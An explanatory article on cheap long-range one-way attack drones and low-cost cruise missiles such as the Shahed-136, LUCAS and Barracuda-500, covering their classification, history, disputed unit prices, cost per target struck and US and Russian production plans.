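# Low-cost autonomous cruise-missile drones and military AI competition

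## What low-cost cruise-missile drones are and where they came from

A low-cost cruise-missile drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies hundreds of kilometres to a target and destroys itself on impact. It costs a small fraction of what an established long-range missile does. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design with a petrol engine and a propeller, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in the tens of thousands. The United States copied it to make LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, which it used against Iran in 2026. Newer weapons, such as the Barracuda-500 from the American company Anduril, have small jet engines and look much more like ordinary cruise missiles.

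Only a few wealthy states used to carry out long-range precision strikes, and they did so sparingly because a single missile could cost a million dollars or more. Cheap weapons let many more states fire many more shots, a change that the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls "precise mass". Armed forces have also begun to put target-recognition software into some of these weapons, which makes them part of the competition between states over military AI. These weapons vary in how autonomous they are, however. The basic Shahed-136 is autonomous only in that it steers itself to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

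### What counts and what does not

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft, usually propeller-driven, built to fly to a target and destroy itself there. A low-cost cruise missile does the same job but has a small jet engine and flies faster. It costs far less than a high-end missile, meaning an established long-range weapon that costs about a million dollars or more. The trade press often calls low-cost cruise missiles "mini cruise missiles."

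Other weapons called drones work differently. A first-person-view drone is also a one-way weapon, but it is used at the front line. A pilot steers it by live video, typically over a few tens of kilometres at most, and its charge weighs a few kilograms. A reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-9 has to fly close to its target to release its weapons, and then flies home. FlightGlobal gives the official range of a JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, as 13 nautical miles (24 km). An aircraft dropping one must therefore enter the area that air defences cover, whereas the crew of a long-range one-way attack drone can stay hundreds of kilometres outside it.

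Loitering munitions are harder to separate from cruise-missile drones. A loitering munition, of which the Israeli Harop is the standard example, circles over an area while a sensor, and usually a human operator, looks for a target. The basic Shahed-136 has no such sensor and flies straight to a fixed point, but makers can add the missing abilities. *Anduril Successfully Tests Prototype Surface-Launched Barracuda-500 Missile* (Overt Defense, 2025) reports Anduril's claim that the Barracuda-500 could loiter for more than two hours. *Did The U.S. Use Kamikaze Drones To Strike Venezuela?* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that LUCAS can use satellite links to attack targets that appear after launch. A weapon's main job is therefore a better test than whether it can loiter. For everything from the Shahed-136 to the Barracuda-500, that job is to fly a long way to a target that the attacker has usually chosen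 in advance.

### Three tiers

Four weapons show how the tiers differ. JASSM-ER is the long-range version of JASSM, a stealthy cruise missile that American fighters and bombers carry.

| Weapon | Tier | Engine | Top speed | Range | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 | One-way attack drone | Piston engine, propeller | 185 km/h | About 2,000 km | 40 kg |
| LUCAS | One-way attack drone | Piston engine, propeller | 194 km/h (related target drone) | 804 km | 18 kg payload (related target drone) |
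| Barracuda-500 | Low-cost cruise missile | Jet | About 930 km/h | Over 930 km | 45 kg |
| JASSM-ER | High-end missile | Jet | High subsonic | Over 930 km | About 450 kg |

These figures vary in reliability. Those for the Shahed-136 come from a US Army training database, cited in The War Zone's 28 February 2026 report on the combat debut of LUCAS. Other estimates of its range run from under 1,000 km to 2,500 km, partly because a heavier warhead leaves less room for fuel. The range of LUCAS comes from a Pentagon fact sheet of 12 March 2026, reported by FlightGlobal. Its listed speed and payload are those of the FLM 136, a practice target from the same manufacturer, SpektreWorks of Arizona. Army Recognition's *U.S. Conducts First Combat Use of LUCAS Kamikaze Drone* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed them for the combat version. If the figures are correct, LUCAS has less than half the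 warhead weight and range of the Shahed-136, which it copies.

*Anduril AGM-189 Barracuda-500* (Parsch, 2026) repeats the range and payload that Anduril claims for the Barracuda-500. The defence publisher Janes prints the same numbers, but this adds little confirmation because they also come from Anduril. Anduril gives the top speed as "up to 500 knots", depending on how the missile is launched and on other factors, according to The War Zone's *Anduril Introduces Barracuda-M That Aims To Disrupt The Cruise Missile Market*.

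The Shahed-136 and the Barracuda-500 weigh roughly 200 and 225 kg and carry nearly the same warhead, but the Barracuda's jet engine makes it much faster. At top speed, a Shahed-136 needs almost five hours to cover 900 km, while a Barracuda-500 needs about one hour at its claimed top speed. A gun crew near the target would have a little more than three minutes to shoot down a Shahed-136 over its last 10 km, and under forty seconds to shoot down a Barracuda-500.

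The Barracuda-500 and JASSM-ER have the same published range and both fly at high subsonic speed, but JASSM-ER carries a warhead ten times as heavy. That warhead can penetrate hardened structures, and the missile's airframe is shaped to reduce its visibility to radar. The Barracuda-500's 45 kg warhead can wreck a radar, a parked aircraft or a fuel tank, but it will do little to a bunker.

Guidance also varies by tier, though less consistently. The Shahed-136 combines satellite navigation, which finds position from signals such as GPS, with inertial navigation, which estimates position from measurements of the aircraft's motion. Neither can detect what is at the coordinates when the drone arrives. JASSM uses both and adds an infrared sensor that picks out the target in the last part of the flight. The Barracuda family has no single guidance system, because Anduril built it around common core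 systems and left much of the rest for buyers to reconfigure.

*2026*, an essay in the newsletter Missile Matters, describes the typical low-cost cruise missile as long and slender, with an air inlet and relatively small wings that often unfold after launch. A slow drone needs bigger wings to stay in the air, and these tend to make it easier to detect. The essay also lists a smaller payload as a usual weakness of drones, but comparing the Shahed-136 with the Barracuda-500 does not support this. It estimates that a middle-tier missile costs $150,000 to $300,000, while most estimates for a propeller drone are in the tens of thousands of dollars.

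### The Geran-5 as a test case

Russia builds its own versions of the Shahed under the name Geran ("geranium"). Most keep the Iranian layout, a triangular wing with a propeller at the back, but the Geran-5 retains little of the Shahed's design. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in January 2026 that the drone has a jet engine, a body about six metres long with conventional wings and a tail, a 90 kg warhead and a range of around 1,000 km.

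The Geran-5 is best classed as a low-cost cruise missile, assuming that Russia builds it for far less than a high-end missile. Its engine, warhead and range fit that class. Its wings fit less well, because the same Ukrainian description gives a span of up to 5.5 metres, nearly the weapon's length, whereas a Barracuda has stubby wings. But wing shape follows from the speed and range that a designer wants, and it matters less to a defender than how fast the weapon arrives. The Iranian Shahed-238 is an intermediate design with a jet engine in what is still recognisably a Shahed, and the choice of label for it is close to arbitrary.

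Whether a fast jet weapon is classified as a drone or a cruise missile affects how successful Ukraine's defence against each appears, because its air force reports the two separately. The boundary between low-cost and high-end weapons is also unclear. Missile Matters places RCM2, a missile from the German arm of the European manufacturer MBDA, between the two groups, at a likely price of $500,000 to $1 million.

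### From the V-1 to the Shahed

Cheap one-way weapons are older than the computer chip. Germany began firing the V-1 at London in June 1944. A crude jet engine drove it at about 640 km/h, gyroscopes held its course, and a counter ended the flight after a preset distance. It carried about 850 kg of explosive about 250 km, and Germany launched thousands, but it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Later cruise missiles, such as the American Tomahawk of the 1980s, could hit a particular building but were too expensive to stock in large numbers. Satellite navigation and mass-market electronics eventually made similar accuracy affordable in simple, cheap weapons more like the V-1.

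The Shahed descends from weapons for attacking radars. In the 1980s, the West German firm Dornier worked on a small triangular-winged drone for this purpose, and Israel developed the idea further. Trevithick names the Israeli Harop, originally designed to attack air defences, as a direct influence on the Shahed-136. It is unclear whether Iranian engineers also copied the German aircraft.

These weapons drew wider attention in September 2019, when an attack combining the two cheaper tiers, drones and small cruise missiles, hit the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly halved the kingdom's oil output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. Saudi officials then displayed the wreckage of 18 drones with a triangular wing like the Shahed-136's and seven small jet-powered cruise missiles.

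Russia started using the Shahed-136 in Ukraine in September 2022 and began attacking the electricity grid with it the following month. Those attacks made four terms familiar. A salvo is a group of weapons fired to arrive close together. An interceptor is anything launched to destroy an incoming weapon, from a missile costing millions of dollars to a small drone. Jamming means drowning out the radio signals a weapon depends on, especially satellite navigation signals. A decoy is a cheap aircraft, often without a warhead, that resembles the real weapon on radar and draws fire away from it.

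### The American copy and its first combat

American work on the two cheaper tiers ran in parallel. The Barracuda-500 grew out of a test-vehicle programme. In 2024 the US Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paid four companies to build and fly inexpensive test vehicles suited to mass production. By March 2025, Parsch writes, the aim had shifted to a low-cost weapon, and two firms remained, Anduril and Zone 5 Technologies. The Air Force designated Anduril's missile the AGM-189A that September. The first version had to be launched from a fighter or dropped on a pallet from a cargo plane. Anduril has since flown one from the ground with a small rocket booster. In July 2026 the Pentagon signed a framework agreement, which sets terms for later purchases, to expand production of such munitions, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Anduril ramp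 up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW*.

A US official told The War Zone that the American military developed LUCAS after it "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. According to FlightGlobal, Ukrainian forces had reportedly recovered that Shahed. The Pentagon showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025. In December, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) that a new unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, had formed a squadron of LUCAS drones. Later that month, a US Navy ship in the Gulf launched one in a test.

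On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which Washington named Operation Epic Fury, and the task force fired LUCAS drones at Iranian targets. According to Reuters (Stone, Jeans and Roulette, 2026), LUCAS reached combat eight months after the Pentagon unveiled it, which is very quick for an American weapon.

Some accounts put the debut earlier, in the American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, states as fact that American forces used LUCAS there "on a large scale", and cites residents' recordings of a Shahed-like engine noise just before the explosions. Trevithick, who examined such videos two days after the raid, thought they were strong evidence of one-way attack drones but did not identify the model. Any small piston engine with a propeller at the back makes much the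 same noise, and US Special Operations Command declined to comment. He said the recordings might show smaller loitering munitions, though the sound and the impacts suggested something larger.

CENTCOM announced in *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) that Task Force Scorpion Strike had used low-cost one-way attack drones "for the first time in combat". The claim covers only that task force, which operates in the Middle East. Venezuela falls under a different command, so the claim does not rule out that another unit had fired LUCAS at Caracas.

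The size of the stockpile is stronger evidence. During the Iran campaign, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the drones were not yet in full-rate production and that the inventory was "in the dozens", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*. A stockpile that small makes large-scale use weeks earlier unlikely, but is consistent with a handful of launches. The first confirmed combat use of LUCAS is therefore 28 February 2026. American forces probably did use a one-way attack drone over Caracas on 3 January, but the evidence does not show which model.

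Little public information exists about how LUCAS performed in Iran. Army Recognition reports that the drones were launched from the ground, mainly against fixed targets such as command posts, air defences and launch sites. CENTCOM did not disclose how many it fired or how many reached their targets. It was satisfied enough to announce a second unit in August 2026, Task Force Falcon Strike, which is to operate one-way attack drones in the air, on the sea and underwater with partner states in the region (CENTCOM, 2026).

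## What each weapon costs, and what each hit costs

Published prices for the Shahed-136 range from about $4,000 to $375,000. Some of that spread is guesswork, because neither Iran nor Russia discloses its costs, but much of it comes from confusing four different figures. Production cost is what the maker spends on parts, labour and running the factory. A contract price is what the buyer pays, which usually adds profit and may include new tooling. An export price is a contract price for a foreign customer, who often also pays for a licence and training, and pays more if there is no other seller. Replacement cost is what another weapon would cost today. It can differ greatly from what the owner originally paid, as Kyiv Independent's *How much does a Russian drone attack on Ukraine cost?* (2025) points out for Shaheds that Russia acquired at different stages of the war.

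The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on the assumed price of each drone and the share that are decoys. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia launched 903 drones at Ukraine over three nights in May 2025. A Ukrainian air force spokesman has said that almost half of the drones Russia sends may be decoys. If half were decoys at $2,500 each and the rest were Shaheds at $20,000, the drones cost Russia about $10 million. If all were Shaheds at $70,000, they cost $63 million.

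### Why Shahed prices disagree

The highest figures are export prices. In February 2024 the hacking group Prana published files it said it had stolen from Sahara Thunder, a front company for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The files describe a deal for Russia to assemble thousands of "Dolphin 632" boats. Defense One's *Russia may be trying to build 10,000 attack drones a year* (2024) gives good reasons to think the boats are Shaheds. The parts lists include avionics, and a slideshow on "motor boat" production contains pictures of the propeller-driven aircraft. Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone. According to Militarnyi's *The cost of Shahed-136 for Russia has been reported*, the price fell to $290,000 each for an order of 2,000, or $193,000 each for 6,000.

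Even the $193,000 figure is incomplete. Defense One describes it as a fee for the licence and components, while Militarnyi puts the whole contract, including technology, equipment and software, at $1.75 billion. The 6,000 drones account for about $1.16 billion of that. Dividing the full contract value by 6,000 gives about $292,000 per drone.

Defense One could not confirm that the files are authentic, partly because much of their metadata was missing. Later articles that repeat the numbers, such as The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, take them from Militarnyi, so they are not independent confirmation. But the price is consistent with what Ukrainian intelligence believes. Egypt Independent quotes a Ukrainian defence intelligence source who said Russia paid an average of $200,000 per drone in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025.

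An export price is a poor guide to what a weapon costs to make. The same files list a jet-powered relative of the Shahed at $1.4 million, which Defense One notes is more than the estimated cost of Russia's Kalibr, a full-sized cruise missile. Iran was selling to Russia, which was at war and had few other suppliers.

Russia's own production should be cheaper. The leaked plans forecast that once Russia made nearly all the parts itself, each drone would cost 4.4 million roubles to produce, which Militarnyi converts to $48,800. The factory would sell it for 14.9 million roubles, or $165,500, more than three times the production cost. Militarnyi suspects that the difference pays for production lines and other investment. The dollar figures also depend on the exchange rate. Militarnyi converts the Iranian deal at about 62 roubles to the dollar and the forecast at about 90. At the earlier rate,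 the forecast production cost would be about $71,000, almost exactly the later Ukrainian figure.

*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists the outside estimates behind the range of $20,000 to $50,000 given in most press reports. An Israeli missile expert suggested $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, and Forbes Ukraine used $50,000. The usual range omits an estimate of about $80,000 from a British analyst who had examined the parts of a captured drone in October 2022. CSIS thought the lowest estimates were realistic for later Russian production, which used Chinese components and cheaper labour. Ukrainians had also recovered a drone with a pared-down engine that lacked a starter and a flywheel. CSIS settled on $35,000, the midpoint of the usual range.

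The CSIS figure is probably too low for a Russian-built Shahed. Khomenko, in *From $300K to $70K*, reports that Ukrainian analysts consider $50,000 to $70,000 more realistic, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* repeats that range for 2026. Khomenko also notes that Ukraine's own long-range drone, the FP-1, reportedly costs $55,000. Ukraine has strong reasons to build cheaply and pays modest wages, so it would be somewhat surprising if Russia made a similar aircraft for over a third less, as the CSIS figure implies. Russia has also been fitting larger warheads and better communications, which raise the cost.

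### The estimate of $4,000 to $7,000 for Iran

All of these figures are for drones that Russia bought or built. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that the Shahed-136s Iran makes for itself cost only $4,000 to $7,000 each to produce. The essay starts from LUCAS, which CENTCOM said costs $35,000 to produce. Iran pays its workers far less and builds a simpler drone, so the Shahed-136 should cost less.

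The essay reaches its figures in two ways. First, its writer asked an academic in Tehran who knows the defence industry. The academic made enquiries and reported a figure of 6 billion rials, or about $4,000 at the March 2026 exchange rate. Second, the essay compares the prices of two tractors of similar size and about 75 horsepower, the Iranian ITM 475 and the American John Deere 5075M. Iran Tractor Company invoiced 8.5 billion rials for its model in early 2025, or 6.8 billion rials without sales tax and the company's margin, then worth about $7,000. The John Deere had a list price of about $50,000, or roughly $35,000 without the dealer's and maker's margins. Manufacturing in the United States therefore costs about five times as much as in Iran, and a fifth of the price of LUCAS is $7,000.

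The weakest evidence is the conversation in Tehran. It is a second-hand report from one unnamed person, and the essay describes the number as unverified.

A subtler problem is that the two calculations use different exchange rates, about 970,000 rials to the dollar for the tractor and about 1.5 million for the drone. At the earlier rate, 6 billion rials would be worth about $6,200, so most of the gap between $4,000 and $7,000 reflects the fall of the rial. The essay acknowledges that a weak currency may make the drones look cheaper than they are. It favours a comparison of resources, in which a Shahed takes about as much Iranian labour and material as a basic tractor. This comparison is more useful for judging how long Iran could keep building them.

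A five-to-one ratio also suits a tractor better than a drone, because it reflects wages and materials that Iran buys at home, such as steel. The essay suggests that Iran may assemble the drone's electronics from imported microcontrollers and antennas. Those cost Iran at least as much as they cost an American firm, and sanctions probably raise the price. The $35,000 for LUCAS may also be a contract price that includes profit, in which case the method divides a price by a ratio of production costs. Removing the profit would lower the estimate for the Iranian drone, while accounting for imported parts would raise it.

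The essay is also wrong that no public estimate comes from the parts of an Iranian-made drone. The British analyst's $80,000 estimate was based on a Shahed captured in October 2022, before Russia had a production line. It is evidence, though it may overstate what Iran pays for the parts. The $4,000 figure also looks low for a 200 kg aircraft with a 50-horsepower engine and a warhead, since Frontliner puts the Gerbera, a small Russian decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000. Iran probably does build the Shahed for well under $35,000, but $4,000 to $7,000 is best treated as the bottom of the plausible range.

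### American prices

Breaking Defense (2026) prices LUCAS at roughly $35,000. *LUCAS*, an article in a defence acquisition newsletter, reports a first production contract of $30 million at $35,000 to $40,000 per drone, which suggests that the familiar $35,000 figure is close to a contract price. TechSpot gives a much wider range of $10,000 to $55,000.

The usual price given for an American low-cost cruise missile is $218,000. That figure is for the Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM), a programme that includes the Barracuda-500 and two competitors. *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026) describes $218,000 as the price the service wants to pay. The figure comes from the Air Force's 2026 budget request, which *Air Force Munitions Gets Big Boost from Reconciliation* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports as $656.3 million for 3,010 missiles.

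Later budgets have not matched it. The Department of Defense (2026) now lists 1,000 missiles for $335 million in 2026, or $335,000 each. For 2027 it requests another 1,000 for $300 million, or $300,000 each. Breaking Defense's *One big FAMMily* (2026) lists a further $55 million separately for a longer-range version. The yearly plans in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's 5-Year Plan* imply an average price of about $350,000 in 2028, rising to more than $500,000 in 2030 and 2031. Over the plan's five years, the Air Force would spend about $12.7 billion on 27,910 missiles, or $454,000 each.

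Mass production ought to lower the price. The price probably rises because the later money also buys more capable missiles; the budget documents mention extended range and long-distance communications as possible additions. Still, an earlier Pentagon project aimed for $100,000 per weapon, so the target had already doubled before the Air Force signed its framework agreements. The Navy's small new missile, MACE, also costs more than the FAMM target, at about $442,000 each ($156 million for 353).

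High-end missiles also have several reported prices. Scanlon puts JASSM at over $1.3 million, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the extended-range version at $1.5 million. The Department of Defense requests $2.0 billion for 821 of them in 2027, or $2.4 million each. Defense Daily's *Air Force May More Than Triple JASSM/LRASM Buy Over FYDP* reports a plan for 3,967 missiles at over $9.5 billion, which gives the same average. Budget averages can include costs beyond the missile itself, so they tend to exceed the prices officials quote.

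Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026) reports that the Navy requested $3.009 billion for 785 Tomahawk missiles, or $3.8 million each. Smaller orders had cost more per missile. Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy requests $3 Billion for 785 Tomahawk missiles* lists 20 for $95.9 million in 2025, or $4.8 million each.

| Weapon | Unit cost | Kind of figure | Source |
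|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136, built by Iran for itself | $4,000–7,000 | Outside estimate of production cost | Phenomenal World |
| Shahed-136, most press reports | $20,000–50,000 | Outside estimates | CSIS |
| Shahed-136, built in Russia, 2025 | About $70,000 | Ukrainian intelligence estimate | Egypt Independent |
| Shahed-136, Iranian sale to Russia | $193,000 | Leaked export price for 6,000 | Militarnyi |
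| LUCAS | About $35,000 | Reported price | Breaking Defense |
| FAMM, Air Force target | About $218,000 | Average in 2026 budget request | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| FAMM, 2027 | $300,000 | Average in budget request | Department of Defense |
| JASSM, usual figure | Over $1.3 million | Reported price | Scanlon |
| JASSM, 2027 | $2.4 million | Average in budget request | Department of Defense |
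| Tomahawk, 2027 | $3.8 million | Average in budget request | Naval News |

JASSM costs six times as much as a FAMM missile at the usual quoted prices, eight times as much in the 2027 request and about five times as much over the five-year plan. Each ratio uses the same kind of price for both missiles, because comparing an Air Force target for one with a budget average for the other would be misleading. The gap is large on all three measures, even though a FAMM missile is unlikely to cost as little as $218,000.

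These prices exclude the cost of launching the weapon. A Tomahawk needs a ship, a submarine or an army launcher, and the first FAMM missiles need an aircraft. Ground crews can launch LUCAS or a Shahed with far simpler equipment, which gives propeller drones a further advantage.

### Cost per target struck

Cost per target struck is a weapon's unit cost divided by the share of weapons that reach their targets. A cheap weapon that rarely reaches its target can therefore cost more per hit than an expensive one that nearly always does.

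CSIS calculated the cost per hit for Russia's strikes on Ukraine. Its researchers and a University of Texas team used data that Petro Ivaniuk compiled from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts. The data cover more than 19,000 weapons from 28 September 2022 to 28 December 2024, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90% of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets, a share that includes decoys and drones that failed for any reason, such as jamming. By contrast, 89.9% of Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 94.6% of Kh-22 cruise missiles got through.

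At $35,000 per drone and a 10% chance of arrival, each target struck cost Russia about $350,000. The missile with the lowest cost per target struck appeared to be the Kh-22, at around $1 million. Russia's S-300 and S-400 air-defence missiles, which it also fires at ground targets, came next, but CSIS discounted them because they are inaccurate in that role and Russia mostly used them at ranges under 150 km. CSIS did not attempt a cost-exchange ratio because the data do not show whether a machine gun, a false navigation signal or an expensive missile stopped each drone.

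The threefold gap is uncertain. CSIS took its Kh-22 price from Forbes Ukraine, though it had rejected that outlet's prices for two other Russian missiles as too high. If the Kh-22 price is also too high, the drone's advantage is smaller. But Russia's Kh-22s come from old Soviet stocks, so Russia cannot simply order more at the price in the study. The data also record whether a weapon got past the defences, which doesn't always mean it hit something. Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, reports that 571 Russian drones evaded interception in June 2026 and that drones struck 485 objects, so some of the 571 must have missed or hit the same object as another drone.

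Decoys could raise or lower the Shahed's cost per hit. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 3,065 strike drones among 5,131 launches that month, so about 40% were decoys. Suppose Russia sends 60 Shaheds at $35,000 each and 40 decoys at $2,500 each, for a total of $2.2 million, and ten aircraft get through. If all ten are Shaheds, each hit costs $220,000. If decoys get through as often as Shaheds do, only six of the ten carry a full warhead, and each hit costs about $367,000. CSIS says decoys may make the Shahed look less cost-effective than it is, but this is true only if defenders stop a larger share of the decoys than of the Shaheds.

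Changes in the hit rate since 2024 matter more. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung puts the interception rate in several major strikes of June and July 2026 at 93% to 96%. The underlying Ukrainian figures count jammed drones as stopped and include decoys. When only 4% to 7% get through, the cost per target struck rises steeply and depends heavily on which unit cost is used.

| Share of drones arriving | At $35,000 per drone | At $70,000 per drone |
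|---|---|---|
| 10% | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| 7% | $500,000 | $1.0 million |
| 4% | $875,000 | $1.75 million |

A $35,000 drone costs less per hit than the Kh-22's $1 million as long as more than 3.5% of the drones get through. At $70,000, more than 7% must get through. At the higher price, which is probably more realistic, the Shahed had lost its advantage over the Kh-22 figure by those strikes in mid-2026. Russia would not necessarily have done better with missiles, because the Kh-22 figure is from 2022 to 2024, and Ukraine was also stopping a high share of cruise missiles by June 2026.

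### The price of being fairly sure

A commander cannot work out from the average cost per hit how many drones to send at one particular target. If each drone has a 10% chance of arriving, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of drones. For 22 drones that is just under 10%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 90%. At $35,000 each, 22 drones cost $770,000, more than twice the average cost per hit. The attacker can expect an average of 2.2 hits, but the extra hits are worth little if one is enough.

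On this measure the drone's lead over the Kh-22 disappears. CSIS's figures imply a unit cost of about $950,000 for the Kh-22, which has a 94.6% chance of getting through. Matching that chance takes 28 drones, which cost $980,000. If each drone's chance of arrival falls to 5%, a 90% chance of hitting one chosen target takes 45 drones, costing almost $1.6 million. The Shahed therefore works best when an attacker has many targets and does not much care which of them it hits on a given night, as in a campaign against an electricity grid.

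This arithmetic assumes that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others', which is rarely true because drones in one salvo face the same jamming, weather and gun crews. If the defence is strong on half of all nights and lets only 2% through, but is weak on the other half and lets 18% through, the average is still 10% and the cost per target struck is unchanged. However, 22 drones then have only a 67% chance of at least one hit. Saturation has the opposite effect, because later drones have a better chance than the average implies if the first ones exhaust the defenders' ammunition.

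### Small warheads and large ones

Counting targets struck treats every hit as equal, but in CSIS's calculation a Kh-22 carries about a tonne of explosive payload and a Shahed about 50 kg. At CSIS's prices, the Kh-22 costs about $1,000 per kilogram of payload that hits its target, and the Shahed about $7,000. CSIS acknowledges this but argues that a Shahed's warhead is enough for many targets. It adds that nightly salvos wear down air defences, open gaps for other missiles and terrorise civilians, effects that a price per kilogram doesn't measure.

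American weapons follow the same pattern less consistently. Before counting losses, JASSM costs about $2,900 per kilogram of warhead at its usual price, and a FAMM missile would cost $4,800 at the Air Force's target price. But LUCAS, which Sandboxx says can deliver 40 pounds (18 kg) of explosive, costs about $1,900 per kilogram. It stays cheaper than JASSM per kilogram delivered if it reaches its target at least two thirds as often.

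Six FAMM missiles at $218,000 each cost $1.31 million, about the same as one JASSM at its usual price. Each FAMM carries a 100-pound (45 kg) warhead, so six deliver 270 kg, or 60% of JASSM's 450 kg. These weights include the steel casing, which makes up much of a penetrating warhead like JASSM's, so the difference in explosive alone is probably smaller.

Total warhead weight is a poor measure of damage. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the charge. A warhead ten times as heavy reaches a little over twice as far and covers about 4.6 times the area. Against soft targets spread over an airfield or a fuel depot, six small warheads would damage about 30% more area than one large one, despite weighing less in total. They could also hit six separate places, and the defenders would have to stop all six.

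Against a bunker, however, JASSM costs far less per target destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* lists "moderately hardened or buried targets" among those for JASSM, which has a penetrating warhead. Six 45 kg warheads that burst on the outside may leave the people and equipment inside unharmed, and so may sixty. The cheap missile's chance of destroying such a target is close to zero even when it arrives, and its cost per target destroyed is its price divided by that chance.

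## How many can be built, and what limits production

A low unit cost matters less if factories cannot build enough weapons. Production figures, like prices, are easy to confuse. Announced capacity is what a manufacturer says it could build, while planned purchases are what a government says it intends to buy. A funded order is a signed contract with money committed to it, and deliveries are the weapons that armed forces have received.

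Production capacity, planned output and deliveries can differ widely for a single missile. In autumn 2025 Anduril officials said that their California factory could build up to 2,000 Barracuda-500s a year, and that a new plant in Ohio could raise the company's rate to 5,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ahead Of Orders, Anduril Plans To Produce New Cruise Missile At Scale*. They planned to build more than a thousand in 2026, though they were still negotiating orders. By July 2026 Anduril was saying that deliveries to the US Air Force would start in 2027. In August an executive at Zone 5, a competitor, called its Rusty Dagger "the only affordable mass cruise missile in production", as quoted in a Naval News report on a US Navy contract for the missile. The company has an interest in saying so, but the remark is hard to reconcile with Anduril building a thousand Barracudas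 in 2026.

### Russian drones and American missiles

Russia's main Shahed factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km from Ukraine. Russia does not publish its output, so the available figures are outside estimates, mostly Ukrainian. In August 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence source quoted by Egypt Independent said that Alabuga was building more than 5,500 drones a month, or about 180 a day. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones of various kinds a day and intended to reach 1,000.

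Launch counts provide a check on these numbers, because Russia cannot for long fire more drones than it builds. Anokhin's count for December 2025 averages 166 launches a day, 99 of them strike drones and the rest decoys. That fits the Alabuga estimate, if that estimate includes decoys, but is only about two fifths of Syrskyi's figure of 404. Russia may have been stockpiling, or Syrskyi's figure may include types that the launch count leaves out, or it may be too high.

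Launches probably rose in 2026. If Ukraine stopped 93% of drones throughout June, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's figure of 571 evading interception would imply about 8,200 launches, or 270 a day. This estimate is rough because the 93% comes from major strikes and the rate on quieter nights may have differed, but it is far below 1,000 a day.

Ukraine says Russia plans to build 1,000 drones a day, but nobody has shown that the factories for this exist. If all 1,000 were strike drones, a year's output would cost about $13 billion at $35,000 each and $26 billion at $70,000. The higher sum is roughly a sixth of Russia's 2026 defence budget. Making a large share of them decoys would lower the cost, but would also mean fewer strike drones.

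American output of high-end missiles is much smaller. Missile Matters' *The United States is Betting Big on Affordable Missiles* (2026) puts scheduled production of JASSM-ER at about 396 in 2026. The line's announced capacity is reportedly around 860 if it makes nothing else. The targets for later years are 1,100 JASSM-ERs a year and, under Raytheon's framework agreements from February 2026, more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year.

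Russia launched 3,065 strike drones in December 2025, nearly eight times the 396 JASSM-ERs the United States planned to build in all of 2026. Much of that gap comes from the size of the weapons. With 50 kg warheads, the drones carried about 153 tonnes in that one month, slightly less than the roughly 178 tonnes that the full year's JASSM-ERs would carry.

### The American low-cost programmes

The United States is seeking weapons that fall between these two kinds. On 13 May 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced framework agreements with Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5 for ground-launched cruise missiles called Low-Cost Containerized Missiles (LCCM). The agreements allow the department to buy over 10,000 missiles in three years, starting in 2027, and fix certain unit costs for each year's production through 2029.

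Anduril says it will deliver at least 1,000 missiles a year for three years, and Leidos plans to deliver 3,000, according to TWZ's *10,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Three Years Procurement Plan Laid Out* (2026). CoAspire and Zone 5 would have to supply about 4,000 between them for the total to reach 10,000. Anduril packs up to 16 missiles into a standard 20-foot shipping container, according to Army Times' *US Army to receive thousands of Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in Anduril deal* (2026). At 16 per container, 10,000 missiles would fill 625 containers.

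The 10,000 missiles are planned purchases. Anduril called its agreement a "production agreement" and wrote that it "will deliver" its missiles. But according to the government's announcement, the contracts are still to come, and the armed services must first assess whether the missiles are militarily useful. Missile Matters therefore describes the deals as covering "potential" production.

The second programme is the Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, which are designed to be launched from under an aircraft's wing or on pallets from a cargo plane. On 15 July 2026 the Department of War announced framework agreements for the programme with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5. The agreements provide for seven-year contracts, with a minimum quantity and a share for every company that qualifies. Companies that stay on schedule can receive extra orders, and new companies may join later.

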